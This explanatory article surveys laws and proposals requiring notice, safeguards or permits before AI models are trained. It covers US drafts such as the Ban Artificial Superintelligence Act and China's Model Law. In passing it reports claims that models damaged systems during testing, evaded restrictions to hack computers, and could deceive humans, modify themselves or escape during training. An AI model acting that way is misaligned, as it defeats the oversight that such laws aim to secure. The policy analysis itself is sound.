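# Pre-training notification and approval provisions in AI laws

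## The stages of building an AI model and the kinds of legal duty

Pre-training notification and approval provisions require the developer of a large AI model to notify a government, or get its permission, before training begins. Such rules are rare. Most AI law applies later, when a company offers a model to the public or when one harms someone, and a newer group of American state laws applies to the company as a whole once it trains very large models. Since 2023, legislators and officials in the United States, the European Union and China have chosen different stages at which to impose duties. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required safeguards before training, and President Trump revoked the federal order that required companies to report planned training runs.

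The requirements a rule can impose depend on what exists when it applies. Before training, a company has a plan and a budget but no model to test. By release, it has a tested model, which its own staff may already be using.

### The life of a large model

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a large set of numeric values, called parameters (many statutes say "weights"), arranged in a certain architecture. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts those values step by step. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

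Work begins with planning. The developer decides the model's size, the amount of training data and which chips to use, and reserves the chips in advance. It now knows roughly how much money and computation the model will require, and it can forecast test scores by extrapolating from smaller models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer cite such forecasts when it argues that its model will not be among the most advanced. Hardly anyone outside the company knows the plan at this stage, except perhaps the chip supplier.

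Pre-training comes next and usually takes weeks or months. The Commission describes it as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds the model's general capabilities. For legal purposes, it treats the model's life as beginning when that run starts, so smaller experimental runs beforehand do not count. Developers save intermediate copies, called checkpoints, and can test them to learn about the model before the run ends. Cloud companies that rent out the chips can also follow progress, though more crudely. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that these companies bill by the hour and can therefore work out how much computation a customer has used. They cannot tell from the bill what the model can do. By this stage there is also a model to steal, and Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier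 AI Regulation*, note that theft or a leak can happen before any release.

Later training makes this raw model useful. Developers fine-tune it by adjusting the weights with further, usually narrower data, and they reward it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation, so a company that has just finished pre-training does not yet know how capable its model will become.

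Developers test the model throughout, and more heavily towards the end. They use standard benchmarks and red teams, people who deliberately attack a model to find dangerous or unwanted behaviour. Measurements now replace forecasts, though only the developer and the outsiders it invites can see them. In the United States those outsiders include the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, the center has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate models before public release.

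A company can use a model internally long before it sells access to it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff often work with fewer restrictions than customers would have. They may use a version that complies with any request, and may let it change experimental code or launch training runs. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, find that developers increasingly use such models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators have no reliable independent way to learn which internal systems exist or what they can do.

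That privacy ends at release, when the developer either runs the model as a service or publishes the weights for download. The equivalent event in EU law is "placing on the market", the first time a company makes the model available on the Union market, whether for money or free of charge. From then on, users, researchers, journalists and competitors can examine the model, and regulators can learn what they find without the developer's help.

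Developers keep training a model after its release, and other people fine-tune it or build products around it. The Commission treats everything the original developer does to the model as part of the same model's lifecycle. Anyone else who modifies it becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Orrick. A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the main ways this happens: longer chains of reasoning, repeated sampling of answers, and software that gives the model tools and a memory.

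### FLOP and compute thresholds

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), better known as Executive Order 14110, defines the term similarly.

Laws count the total number of operations in a training run, which is easy to confuse with the speed of the chips, measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler cite the Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, some 10,000 chips would take a year to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in Executive Order 14110, and real runs need more because chips seldom sustain their rated speed. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI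 Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defined a covered model by a total of more than 10^26 operations, together with a cost above $100 million, and a computing cluster by a speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would pass the model's operations threshold in about twelve days.

Although the worry is about what a model can do, AI laws count training operations mainly because the count identifies potentially dangerous systems in advance, easily if imperfectly, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). The total is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, and the developer chooses both before training. Heim and Koessler add that the count tracks capability, since research on "scaling laws" has found that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular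 way as training computation rises. A cloud provider can also verify the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Because computation costs money, a high threshold generally excludes small firms.

A compute threshold attaches legal consequences to the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model which generates language, images or video is "general-purpose", and the AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. The American threshold of 10^26 is ten times higher, but training computation was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, a pace that would cover the difference in about twenty months.

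Sources disagree about which computation to count toward the total. The preamble to the EU Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% in the cases they knew in 2024. They also regard training computation as a first filter that helps identify which models deserve a closer look but is a poor guide to the precautions each one needs. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation required for a given capability. Computation at the time of use can also substitute for training. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another that reasons longer over each answer. None of the EU, US and British thresholds he surveys counts computation at the time of use.

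### Four kinds of duty

Notice means telling the government something without having to wait for an answer. Under the AI Act (current text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the systemic-risk threshold or it becomes known that the model will. Under the guidelines, the developer should give the estimated computation to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at the estimate.

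Other laws require developers to adopt safeguards themselves. SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to protect against unauthorised access, be able to shut the model down completely and write a safety protocol. They would have had to send the state's Attorney General a redacted copy of the protocol, but would not have needed anyone's approval to start training.

In a filing, the developer submits documents that an authority accepts and puts on record. China requires this for many AI services open to the public. Filing resembles registration, but it can work much like approval where officials can decline to accept the documents.

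A permit requirement makes an activity unlawful until the government approves it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal that borrows from American aircraft certification, describes a regime in which a firm cannot market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on safety experiments. Chinese scholars have drafted narrower laws that require permits only for activities on a "negative list".

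A law can impose any of these duties at any stage. Suppose a company wants to start training on 1 March and release the model on 1 December. A law could require it, by 1 March, to send a letter, have its security in place, get its documents accepted or hold a permit. Another law could require the same things by 1 December, when the letter would describe a finished model instead of a plan. Real proposals vary either the duty or the stage and keep the other fixed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a duty before training that would become stricter over the years, from notice to a risk assessment and perhaps eventually to approval. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring two permits, one before training and one before release.

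### Six views and where the laws stand

Six views of when the law should act lie behind these rules:

- Governments should approve the most powerful training runs, or listed kinds of AI research, before they start.
- Developers should have safeguards in place before training, without having to ask permission.
- Developers should notify the government of a large training run when they plan it, or once they know it will cross a threshold.
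- The state should step in at release, through a filing or a review of the finished model.
- Duties should attach to a company once it trains very large models, whatever stage its next model has reached.
- The law should leave training alone and regulate what people do with AI and the harm that follows.

Much of the American material is recent. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* covers a similar Illinois law from July that also requires independent audits. In Congress, Sanders and Casar propose to outlaw superintelligent systems and to pause other advanced development until a new agency has rules and a review process (*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Advanced systems would then need federal approval before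 deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft by Senate negotiators.

| Law or proposal | When it applies | Kind of duty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese scholars' draft AI laws | Before listed research or development | Permit | Proposed by academics |
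| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | During development, then before release | Ban and pause, then permit | Proposed |
| SB 1047 (California) | Before training, with more duties before use or release | Safeguards | Vetoed 2024 |
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Planned or ongoing training | Notice | Revoked 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 52 (EU) | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing the model will | Notice | In force |
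| Generative AI rules (China) | Before a public service opens | Filing | In force |
| Senate negotiators' draft (US) | At release | Government power to block | Proposed |
| Executive order of June 2026 (US) | Before release | None; voluntary government access | In force |
| SB 53 (California) | Once a company trains very large models | Safeguards and notice | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Once a company trains very large models | Safeguards and notice | Signed; effective 1 January 2027 |
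| SB 315 (Illinois) | Once a company trains very large models | Safeguards, notice and audits | Signed; effective 1 January 2027 |

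## Proposals to require government approval before training

Supporters of a permit to train think that release is too late for a government to step in, because a model can be dangerous while it is still on its developer's servers. A thief can copy the model's weights or an employee can leak them, and no regulator can recall a copy once it is out. The model might also do damage by itself during testing, which the sponsors of the newest American bill say has already happened.

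Supporters also argue that the decision should not be left to AI companies. "Private AI companies lack the right incentives to address this risk fully," Jason Green-Lowe, who directed an advocacy group in Washington, argued in the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024). Senator Bernie Sanders makes the same case against Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In a September 2026 announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his office lists the companies' promises to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful to back up those promises. Sanders said that company leaders admit they do not fully understand the technology, so "it is irresponsible for society to allow them to move forward".

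The main difficulty is that the agency would not yet have a model to test, so it would have to judge a plan, a forecast and the company's record.

### The licensing debate of 2023

The idea of requiring government approval before training entered American politics in the spring of 2023. In March, more than 1,000 researchers and business leaders signed an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". They asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Senator Bernie Sanders later quoted the letter in the findings of one of his bills.

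At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. His written testimony mentioned both development and release, so his proposal could have covered training. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also testified, wanted a safety review modelled on drug regulation before a system went into wide use, which would have covered release but not training.

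In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues were more explicit about timing. Their main option was a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, but they also considered adding a licence to develop one. This was partly because models could be stolen, and partly because companies use models internally or with small groups of testers well before a wide release, and might never sell some of them. A development licence could require security against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. They thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023 and would become justified only if models posed severe risks to public safety.

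In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for an AI law. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A licensed company would need programmes for risk management, data governance, incident reporting and testing. The licence would apply to the company, and the framework did not specify whether the company had to hold it before starting a training run. The framework set timing only for the testing, which had to take place before deployment.

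Both Altman and Anderljung's group considered control over training, Marcus did not, and the senators left the matter open. None of them had drafted a statute. In early 2024, the consultancy Gladstone AI recommended, in an action plan commissioned by the State Department, that companies should need permission to train models above a set level of computation. The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) presents the center's draft law as the counterpart to one part of that plan.

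### A draft with a true permit to train

The Center published the draft in April 2024 as model legislation for members of Congress to borrow from. *RTFB*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reviews it clause by clause. A new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would sort AI systems into four tiers. A system whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP would start in the lowest tier and face no restrictions. That threshold is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the usual American one.

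A developer planning to train a system with 10^24 or more operations would have to register its training plan in advance, including the maximum computation, the system's purpose and the hardware's location. It would then have to test the system every month. If the system scored 80% on any of several listed benchmarks, the developer would have to report the result and stop training, because the system would now be in the "high-concern" tier. That tier also includes any system with a capability that could pose a major security risk and any system at or very near the frontier.

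High-concern systems need permits, and the draft has four of them: for the hardware, for training, for possessing the weights and for deployment. The training permit covers one particular system, and a developer that wants to add features missing from its application must apply again. In the application, the developer would set out:

- the greatest capabilities it intends the system to have, and why they are safe;
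- a theory that predicts how those capabilities will develop during training;
- what it will do if the predictions fail, including a full halt and a report to the government;
- a maximum amount of computation, with a schedule;
- how it will detect intruders and keep the model from escaping during training;
- who will receive information about the run, inside the company and in government, and when.

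This list is how the draft deals with the fact that officials cannot test a model before it is trained. They instead hold the developer to its own forecast of the model's capabilities. If the model turns out more capable than predicted, the plan for a halt takes effect, so the permit would continue to constrain the developer during training. How well this works depends heavily on whether developers can make forecasts precise enough to be proven wrong.

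A panel of three officials, drawn at random, would decide each application within 60 days with help from private technical evaluators. The draft calls these human officials "AI Judges". They could ask for revisions or attach conditions such as outside audits, limits on computation or compulsory insurance. A company that lost could appeal to a board and then to a court. The wait for a decision could last as long as the training run, and the company would need another permit before release. Developers of narrow systems, such as those for weather forecasting and fraud detection, could avoid most of this process by submitting a form of less than two pages.

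Anyone who trained a system after being refused a permit, or knowingly broke a permit's conditions, would commit a felony, which thezvi reads as carrying 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without applying would be a misdemeanour, carrying six months to a year. He dislikes the incentive this creates, because a company that expected a refusal would do better not to apply. The President could also declare an AI emergency for up to a year and, during it, suspend permits, seize weights or order a general moratorium.

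thezvi supports most of the draft's aims, but he worries about how much it leaves to the panels. They would score applications on a list of factors, including the applicant's reputation, and the draft sets no passing mark. A developer could gather its chips and staff without knowing what would win approval, while officials could favour insiders or turn away an owner they disliked. He concedes that fixed technical rules have their own weakness, since a determined company could satisfy the letter of them and ignore the purpose. He also thinks that the appeals run the wrong way. The company gets several attempts to overturn a refusal, although the worse mistake would be to approve a dangerous run.

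Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the draft an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint", an objection that applies to any requirement for a government permit to train. Jules Robins, another reader quoted by thezvi, raised the practical concern that developers might learn to train frontier models across scattered, ordinary computers, where an agency that monitors specialised hardware would miss them.

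The Center hoped that congressional offices would use all or part of the text. It has since published a successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which it describes in terms of testing requirements.

### The Romney bill of 2024

The first serious frontier AI bill in Congress would have let a new office in the Commerce Department block a model's release, but it would not have required a permit to train one. Mitt Romney, a Republican from Utah, introduced the bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, in the Senate in December 2024 with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent.

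The bill covered models that were accessible to users in the United States, were trained with more than 10^26 operations, and were either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear development or cyber operations. Before deploying such a model, a developer would have to run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results with a written notice. The office could then open a review, limited to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and would have 90 days from accepting the notice to finish it. The head of the office, an under secretary confirmed by the Senate, could prohibit deployment after finding that the developer had not sufficiently reduced those risks. The developer could ask for a second review, also within 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

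Knowingly deploying a prohibited model would carry up to 10 years in prison. Breaking any other rule in the bill could cost up to $1 million a day. The bill does not expressly ban releasing a model during the 90 days, and the criminal penalty applies only after a prohibition, although the Secretary could have barred such releases through regulations on timing.

The bill placed weaker requirements on training. Developers would have had to follow federal standards for red-teaming and related techniques during development, including when selecting data, and cybersecurity standards to protect the weights. Owners of very large data centres would have had to report the locations of those centres. These rules address theft, the first concern behind requiring a permit to train, but would not have let anyone refuse a training run. They do less about a company's own use of its model, because the bill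 defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore have kept a prohibited model and used it internally.

Romney introduced the bill about two weeks before that Congress ended and before his own retirement from the Senate. It died without a vote.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders first tried to limit the supply of computing power through the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill he introduced in March 2026. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed other laws, including one requiring the federal government to approve AI products before release. Under the bill, companies could keep training models with the chips they already had.

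Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill targets AI development itself. It combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a permission system that would follow the pause. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

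The ban defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or loss of power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar set a lower bar for the first definition. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so.

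The ban also covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence (Del Schlangen, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, Reason, 2026). The bill lists six such characteristics, the first of which is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include hacking into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions (Reason; *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, Roll Call, 2026). No person could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics. The ban on deployment extends to internal use, which Romney's bill did not cover.

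The pause applies to systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, the same threshold the EU uses. It would start as soon as the Act became law. By Stan's account, it would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so it has no fixed length. A long confirmation fight, a small budget, or a president with no interest in staffing the department would prolong it.

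After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get approval before public deployment. Roll Call describes the plan only as a submission, so it looks more like a filing than a permit for each training run. But because a company could not build without a charter, the department would in effect license the developer before training and the model before release. A board of scientific experts would advise the department.

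Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that cancels a company's charter and forces it to dissolve permanently.

### Whether the ban reaches existing models

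Schlangen's main objection is that the Act would outlaw AI that companies already run. He cites the sponsors' announcement of the bill, in which they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The Act lists both traits. He also cites a November 2026 estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in research. He writes that people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. Because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations, a developer could not avoid them just by showing that it had not meant to break the law.

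The sponsors' closest thing to a reply came earlier, on the day they introduced the bill. According to Roll Call, Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. His remarks address the breadth of the pause, which has a threshold, but do not explain the list of traits, which has no threshold.

Schlangen seems to be right about the wording, and the sponsors may also have intended the result, at least in part. Sanders and Casar say the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as unauthorised cyberattacks. That task would make little sense if no existing system had such capabilities. A developer might then keep its model by removing the dangerous capability. This is easier to imagine for a narrow skill than for the ability to speed up AI research, which consists largely of writing code and running experiments.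 A model that lost that ability would probably lose much of its commercial value too.

Some critics who share the sponsors' fears have other doubts. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory U.S. pause without an international agreement. The Act would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. President Trump, who would have to sign the Act, told the United Nations that same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

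Employees of leading AI developers, which the bill would restrict, have endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the same story. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

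### Casar's narrower ban

Casar has since proposed starting with a narrower bill. In November 2026, a day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Days later he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be "a really important priority" in the next Congress and might attract Republican support.

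Such a bill would drop the cabinet department and the general pause, and it would target a kind of work rather than an amount of computation. This would address the concern better in one respect, because a company can automate its research with a model it has already trained, but the work is harder to define. When asked how the ban would work, Casar referred to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which, Reason notes, uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. Developers already use AI for much of their ordinary programming, so a workable law would have to specify when that becomes AI building its successor. Casar has not yet offered a text that does so.

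No country is known to have enacted a law requiring a permit to train an AI model. American proposals have gone no further than testimony, model legislation, or bills that never reached a vote. In China, a permit requirement for work on a model before its release appears only in scholars' draft laws.

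## Permits for listed AI research in Chinese scholars' draft laws

In August 2023 a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution in Beijing, published the Model Law, a draft AI law that would require a permit before some AI research could begin. Zhou Hui, a specialist in internet law, led the group. Under the Model Law, a new government office would keep a "negative list" of AI products and services, and anyone wishing to develop or offer something on the list would first need the office's permission. The draft contains no compute threshold. The group has since revised the text, and other scholars have written a rival draft that puts extra duties on "critical AI". No Chinese ministry or legislature has adopted any of these texts as an official bill.

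### Where the negative list comes from

China already uses negative lists to control which businesses may enter which industries. Shanghai's free-trade zone published one for foreign investors in 2013. A national market-access list followed in 2018 and applies to both Chinese and foreign investors. It bars some activities and requires government permission for others. Activities not on the list don't need that kind of approval. Companies like this system because officials must list in advance what they intend to control.

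Zhou Hui explained the drafters' choice of a list in an essay for Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法* ("Artificial Intelligence Law", 2024), a collection by Chinese legal scholars. He wrote that because AI was changing fast and still had a long way to develop, the drafters wanted to avoid vague risk grades that would upset companies' plans and raise their compliance costs. With a list, the state could check the most dangerous activities in advance and supervise the rest more lightly, after the fact.

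Another drafter, Wang Jun, thought that consumers' distrust was holding the industry back. "Clear and specified obligations can significantly improve the business environment," she said, according to a contributor to *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum run by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Both arguments depend on a list precise enough for a company to tell whether its project is on it, but the drafters did not write the list themselves.

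### What Model Law 1.0 would require

DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) prints the first version's 73 articles in Chinese and English. Under Article 23, the national body in charge of AI, which Article 12 names the National AI Office, would lead the writing of the list. The office would consider how important a type of AI is to the economy and society, and the harm to national security, the public interest, economic order or people's rights if someone attacked, altered, destroyed, stole or misused it. It would update the list periodically.

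This formula closely follows the one China's Data Security Law of 2021 uses to grade data. It suits data well because data does nothing by itself, but it is less suited to the fear behind some of the American proposals, that a model might do damage without anyone attacking or misusing it.

Under Article 24, a developer would need a permit before "research and development" of anything on the list, and a provider would need one before offering it. Article 71 shows that research and development includes training, because it describes AI developers as people or organisations that design algorithms, label training data, extract features, train and optimise models, and test and deploy them. A laboratory would therefore need its permit before labelling data, well ahead of the main training run. Article 24 prohibits unpermitted research and development whoever carries it out, so it would also cover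 a company that sells its models. This matters because the Chinese wording defines a developer as someone who does only development work.

The draft lists products and services, which makes it harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a system built only to read X-rays. A general-purpose model could end up in hundreds of products, a few of them listed, and the draft does not explain whether that possibility is enough to require a permit to train it. Article 43 gives developers of "foundation models" separate duties, such as setting up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders and publishing a yearly social responsibility report. Those duties apply whether or not the model is on the list, and they do not include getting a permit.

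To get a permit under Article 25, the applicant must be a legal entity established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge. It must have dedicated staff with expertise in quality, safety, human oversight and compliance, and reliable systems for quality management, data security and ethics review. It also needs technical safeguards, an emergency plan, and suitable premises, equipment and funding. These conditions all concern the organisation, and the draft sets no limit on the planned model's capabilities.

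Most of the documents required by Article 26 prove that the applicant meets these conditions. Two of them, a summary of logs from the applicant's technical safeguards and a report assessing the security of the AI, are odd requirements for work that has not started. The article requires the same documents at either stage, so while a company with a finished model could supply both, a laboratory applying to begin research would have to rely on its earlier models or describe its plans. Unlike the Center for AI Policy's American draft, the Model Law does not require a forecast of the model's capabilities, so getting a permit would depend mostly on whether the laboratory is competent and well run.

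**Review.** Article 27 gives the office 10 working days for a preliminary check of the papers. The office can ask for missing ones, and the application lapses if the applicant fails to supply them without good reason. The office must decide within 45 days of accepting the application, including the preliminary check. The head of the office can extend this by 10 days, for a maximum of 55, close to the 60 in the Center's draft. The office must give written reasons for a refusal. The article sets no consequence for missing the deadline.

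Applicants whose research might affect national security could wait longer, because Article 52 also requires them to pass a security review, the result of which is final. The draft leaves the time limit to the office.

Each permit would state its duration and scope. Under Article 29, the holder must apply again if it goes beyond that scope, or if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risks. Article 28 lets the office suspend the permit of a holder that breaks the law and has a major security incident, repeated incidents or repeated penalties. The office can revoke the permit if the holder misses the deadline for correcting the problem, or has another incident or penalty after the suspension.

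Neither article deals directly with a model that turns out more dangerous than expected while its developer is obeying every rule. The office would probably have to use Article 54, which lets it summon a developer when it finds a significant risk, demand changes, and order a halt if it believes the work may cause harm.

**Penalties.** Article 63 would let the office stop unlicensed research and fine the offender up to 4% of its revenue in the previous year. It mistakenly refers to a breach of Article 32, which entitles the public to ask the office for explanations, instead of Article 24, which bans unlicensed work. The same error is in the Chinese original. The Chinese text of Article 64 also wrongly cites Article 42, instead of Article 49, for a rule on cancelling filings.

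The intention of Article 63 is clear enough, since it goes on to describe research without a permit. A legislature would still have to correct the article, because the general penalties in Article 61 apply only to Articles 34 to 51 and do not cover the ban either.

These penalties are much milder than the prison terms in the Center's draft. The Model Law leaves crimes to other legislation, and Article 69 exempts an offender from administrative punishment if its compliance programme passes an evaluation.

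### A laboratory planning a listed model

Suppose the office has listed systems that help to design viruses, and a laboratory in Hangzhou wants to build one for vaccine research. The laboratory applies on 1 March, and the office accepts the application the same day. By mid-March the office has checked that the documents are complete. It must decide by 15 April, or by 25 April if its head allows the extension. Until then the laboratory cannot lawfully train the model, design its algorithms or label data for it. But the laboratory must already have suitable facilities to qualify, so it may be paying for idle chips while it waits.

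After the permit arrives and training begins, the team finds a method in June that makes the model much better at predicting which mutations help a virus spread. This technical improvement changes the risks, so the laboratory has to apply again and may wait another 55 days. The draft does not specify whether the laboratory can continue under the old permit while it waits, but any work beyond that permit's scope is illegal.

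The laboratory hopes to offer the finished system to hospitals on 1 December, so it needs permission to provide the system as well as to develop it. The draft is unclear on whether a single permit could cover both. If it could, the office might approve a model's release before the model had been trained.

If the laboratory had started in March without a permit, the office could have ordered it to stop. With revenue of 200 million yuan the year before, it would have faced a fine of up to 8 million yuan. A start-up with no revenue would have faced no fine. This is a weakness in a rule aimed at research, because a laboratory may spend years training models before it sells anything.

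If the model had not been listed, the laboratory could have trained it without telling the government, tested its security as Article 33 requires, and launched it on 1 December. Under Article 44, it would then have had 10 working days to file its contact details, the product's name and area of use, the types of algorithm in it, and a safety self-assessment. If the papers were complete, the authority would have had another 30 working days to put them on record and issue a number (Article 45). The product could have been in use for nearly two months before the filing was complete. China's actual rules for generative AI are stricter on this point and require many services to file before they open to the public.

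### What outside readers made of the list

Most of the commentators at DigiChina's forum in August 2023 liked the draft's general design. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which produced the English translation, called the approach flexible and pragmatic. He welcomed the duties on foundation models and human control, and took them as evidence that Chinese experts were coming to share some foreign concerns about advanced AI. The writer Johanna Costigan preferred the draft to the open letters that Western AI leaders had signed that year, because the academy's scholars had drafted a complete law instead of a short warning.

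Several commentators worried that the draft did not include the list itself. Jason Zhou found the draft "hazy" about which capabilities counted as high-risk. Mingli Shi warned that a long, broad or vague list could hold back the technology that the drafters wanted to help, and objected that the draft gave no details or criteria. Article 23 does give criteria, but they are broad enough to justify listing almost any important system. A bank's fraud detector and a city's traffic system could both be listed, because both are important to the economy and would do harm if someone tampered with them.

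The draft partly answers this objection. Article 73 requires the office to publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect, so companies would know what was on it before they needed permits. The office would have to publish later changes promptly, but with no minimum notice period. The draft also has no rule for a laboratory that is halfway through training when its project is added to the list.

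Shi also doubted that a National AI Office could take charge as the drafters hoped. China's privacy law gave one agency the job of coordinating enforcement, but several others still share the work. She thought the new office would need explicit powers and that existing agencies would have to lose some of theirs. Otherwise, an applicant could get a research permit from one body and then have to answer to three others about the same model.

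The research permit attracted little discussion. Jason Zhou noted that listed items would need approval before being "developed or released", but Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, described the licence only as something a service would need before entering the market. Qiheng Chen welcomed the duties on companies that build foundation models but criticised the draft for treating open-source projects like any others, because some come from researchers who cannot afford ongoing compliance.

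### Who gained exemptions in later versions

*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024), which appeared in April 2024, partly met Chen's objection. It had a wider group of authors, who came from 20 academies and universities and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

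Version 2.0 keeps the permit requirement for listed research. In his essay for Yang and colleagues, Zhou Hui describes a system of advance supervision in which both the research and the provision of listed AI need permits. Version 2.0 mainly relaxes the rules for unlisted AI. Version 1.0 required every provider of an unlisted product to file, but version 2.0 requires this only of providers with more than a certain number of users. Groups that only do research do not have to file.

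In the new version, developers who offer open-source AI free of charge could also have their legal liability reduced or removed under certain conditions. Zhou Hui puts this rule in the chapter on liability and does not mention an exemption from the permit, so an open-source laboratory working on a listed system would apparently still have to apply for one. The new version would also relax some duties to protect personal information during the development of foundation models, offer tax credits for spending on safety, and create special AI zones where cities would have more freedom to set their own rules.

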